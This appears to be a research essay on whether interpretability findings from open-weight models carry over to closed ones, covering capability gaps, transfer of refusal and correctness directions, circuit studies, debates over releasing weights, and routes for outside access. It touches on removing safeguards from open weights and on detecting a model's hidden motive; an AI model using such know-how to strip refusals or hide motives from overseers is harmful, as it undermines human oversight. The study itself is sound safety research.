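Open models would be good substitutes for closed ones if they were similar enough, and they are fairly close in capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

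Mozilla reached a similar figure, 4.4 months, from data on how long a task models can complete. The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag implies that they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The gap may be wider in some areas that matter for safety. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK institute estimated four to seven months. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and argues that the public ones understate the overall gap by almost a factor of two. Laboratories also have unreleased models, which these comparisons can't fully cover.

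Even a gap of zero wouldn't settle the matter for interpretability, because two models can score the same and work differently inside.

### Tests of whether findings carry over

The most encouraging direct test is in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026). They tried to transfer three tools between every pair of 11 open models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. The tools were a direction that makes a model refuse requests, a direction that scores possible answers by how likely they are to be correct, and a probe for whether a film review is positive.

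For each pair, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map between the activations:

target activation ≈ W × source activation + b

The map translates a direction found in the source model into one for the target. They then compared it with the direction they found in the target itself:

recovery = (carried − baseline) / (own − baseline)

Qwen2.5-7B's own direction raised accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, from 52% to 78%. A carried direction that reached 75% would recover about 88% of that gain.

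| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Accuracy of sentiment probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled examples of the task | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| None (random direction) | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The first three columns of results show recovery, where a negative value means the direction did worse than using no tool. The best carried probes matched the targets' own sentiment probes, which averaged 89.5%. Model size and family made little difference with the best map. A refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had 101% recovery in a 70-billion-parameter one.

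The choice of prompts mattered much more. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC but no candidate answers, so the map had little information about how either model represents a question followed by an answer. This may explain why some earlier transfer attempts failed.

An outsider can't use this method on Claude, because fitting the map requires activations from both models. A laboratory could use it on its own model, and adding just 32 unlabelled prompts to the ordinary questions was enough to map the refusal direction. A solo researcher could therefore publish a direction found in Qwen and the prompts that define it, then ask a laboratory to test it in a closed model. That would take the laboratory far less work than repeating the study.

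Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, are more pessimistic. They compared the activations of 16 open models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems, using a similarity score (CKA) that runs from 0 to 1. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be right. The average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models take in a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently.

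Their own baseline makes these scores hard to interpret. Models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the agreement may come from the architecture. A single direction can also transfer between models whose overall similarity is low. Armstrong and colleagues transferred their correctness direction between models, in most cases at a layer three-quarters of the way through, where Usama and Chang would probably expect the models to differ. But transferring a direction is a much weaker result than transferring an explanation of how a model reaches its answer.

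Results for whole circuits are more mixed. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) used circuits from small models to predict those in larger ones. This worked best between Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and less well for larger gaps in size and for Qwen2.5. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) found that the design of the attention layers shaped circuits more reliably than size did. Circuits tended to concentrate in one or two heads in models whose attention heads share some of their calculations, and were more diffuse in models without this sharing. Companies often don't publish such details of closed models, so an outsider may not know which open model is the closest match.

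Anthropic's internal research also offers one suggestive result. An earlier study found that Claude Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme before it starts the line, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of the same planning in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, replacing the activation at the end of the first line with one for "mouse" consistently changed the rhyme when this was done at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. The same kind of replacement did nothing in Opus 4.6, though steering sometimes worked. In Opus, the plan may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several words. Someone who had studied only Haiku might have predicted Opus's behaviour correctly but its mechanism wrongly. Both models also come from the same company, so the planning they appear to share is weak evidence about Gemma or Qwen.

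### Faults and tools that don't carry over

Some faults come from a particular model's training. For example, nobody would have found out why Opus 4.6 switched languages by studying Gemma, even if the two models were similar in other ways.

Tools also tend to come out later than the models they work on. When Anthropic released NLAs for open models, for example, they covered none of the Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4 models, which were already out. A researcher who relies on ready-made tools is therefore usually further behind the frontier than the four-month gap suggests.

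Success at 27 billion parameters also does not guarantee success in a much larger model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training NLAs may be too expensive at frontier scale, although Anthropic managed it for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 NLA reconstructed activations less accurately than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions scored best on four of five tests. Results also depend on which layer an NLA is trained on. In the experiment with a hidden motive, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the motive, while NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through did not. Outsiders cannot try several layers of a closed model as its developer can, so they can only guess which would work.

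### Reasons for and against releasing weights

Developers' main safety argument for keeping weights closed is that they can't undo a release. A company that finds a serious problem in a closed model can change or withdraw it, but it can't do this with copies that people have downloaded. Thinking Machines Lab explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that anyone can use public weights, including people who want to cause harm, and that the effect on the balance between attack and defence is uncertain. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove a model's safeguards.

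Companies also have commercial reasons to keep weights closed. Weights are expensive to produce, and Hedlin cites reports that open-weight companies find it harder to raise money because they give their main product away.

Thinking Machines Lab released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It argues that safe open models are public goods because they let many people do safety work and inspect choices made in training. Hedlin thinks a US ban on open models would increase the danger, because other countries would adopt Chinese ones and American developers would have less chance to spread better safeguards. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

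The two sides disagree mainly about how much risk one more release adds. Thinking Machines Lab judged that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is a sensible test, but a company that applies it strictly will rarely release a model with dangerous new abilities, so outsiders will be unable to study the models that worry people most.

The safety case for withholding an old model is weaker when a more capable open-weight model is already available. Claude Haiku 3.5 scores about 128 on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, well below the 141 scored by OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. If Anthropic released Haiku's weights, outsiders could directly check several of Anthropic's best-known findings, including the Dallas graph. A general index can't rule out a specific danger, and Anthropic may have other reasons to keep the design secret, but a release would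 probably help independent researchers a lot at little risk.

### Ways in without the weights

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that anyone without white-box access needs the model holder's cooperation to learn more than they can observe from outside. The holder can cooperate in several ways, but few would be open to someone working alone.

A fellowship inside a laboratory is the most realistic way for an individual to work on closed models. Kit Fraser-Taliente was in Anthropic's fellowship programme when he invented the NLA method, so a temporary post can lead to important work. But fellowships admit only a few people, and the company chooses them. Fellows are also not independent during the fellowship, so it is better for developing methods than for checking the company's claims.

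Remote access could reach more people. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposed extending NDIF's approach to closed models. Researchers would send experiments to a provider that holds the weights, and limits on downloads would make theft slow and easy to notice. If a model's weights took up 1.56 TB and all users together could download 5 GB a day, copying the weights would take more than ten months, even if nobody downloaded anything else.

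This scheme could be open to individuals, and it is the only one here that would let many outsiders patch a closed model. But NDIF's published lists contain only open-weight models, and a closed model's activations might reveal things its developer wants to protect. A company could start by returning only feature strengths or NLA descriptions, which would reveal less but also be less useful for research.

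Thinking Machines Lab recommends staged release, in which a company widens access to a model as evidence of its safety builds up. The stages could include a monitored interface, fine-tuning on the company's servers and access for vetted defenders. An individual could probably use the interface and perhaps the fine-tuning, but neither exposes the model's activations. Vetting is likely to favour established organisations. All four outside parties that tested Inkling before its release were organisations.

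Other proposals would require outside testing. Developers now decide who gets access, often limit it to black-box use, and rarely grant it more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks such as loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei goes further and proposes placing evaluators inside laboratories.

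The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed that month, is weaker. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that it promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines. Any of these plans could create jobs for interpretability researchers at testing organisations, but none seems likely to accept individuals who apply on their own. Evaluators can also meet a duty to test without seeing a model's activations.

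*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, a 2025 paper, proposes that laboratories publish small relatives of their closed models for anyone to download. This proposal would suit individuals best. The paper cites a steering method that worked between models of different sizes as evidence that findings from small models would carry over to much larger ones. But Armstrong and colleagues' own results provide better support because, as they note, the models in the steering study had at most 3 billion parameters.

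A small open-weight relative of a closed model would be more useful if the laboratory trained it on the same examples, because it might then pick up some of the same faults, such as answering English prompts in Russian. A relative that shared only the architecture would probably be little more useful for finding those faults than Gemma or Qwen.
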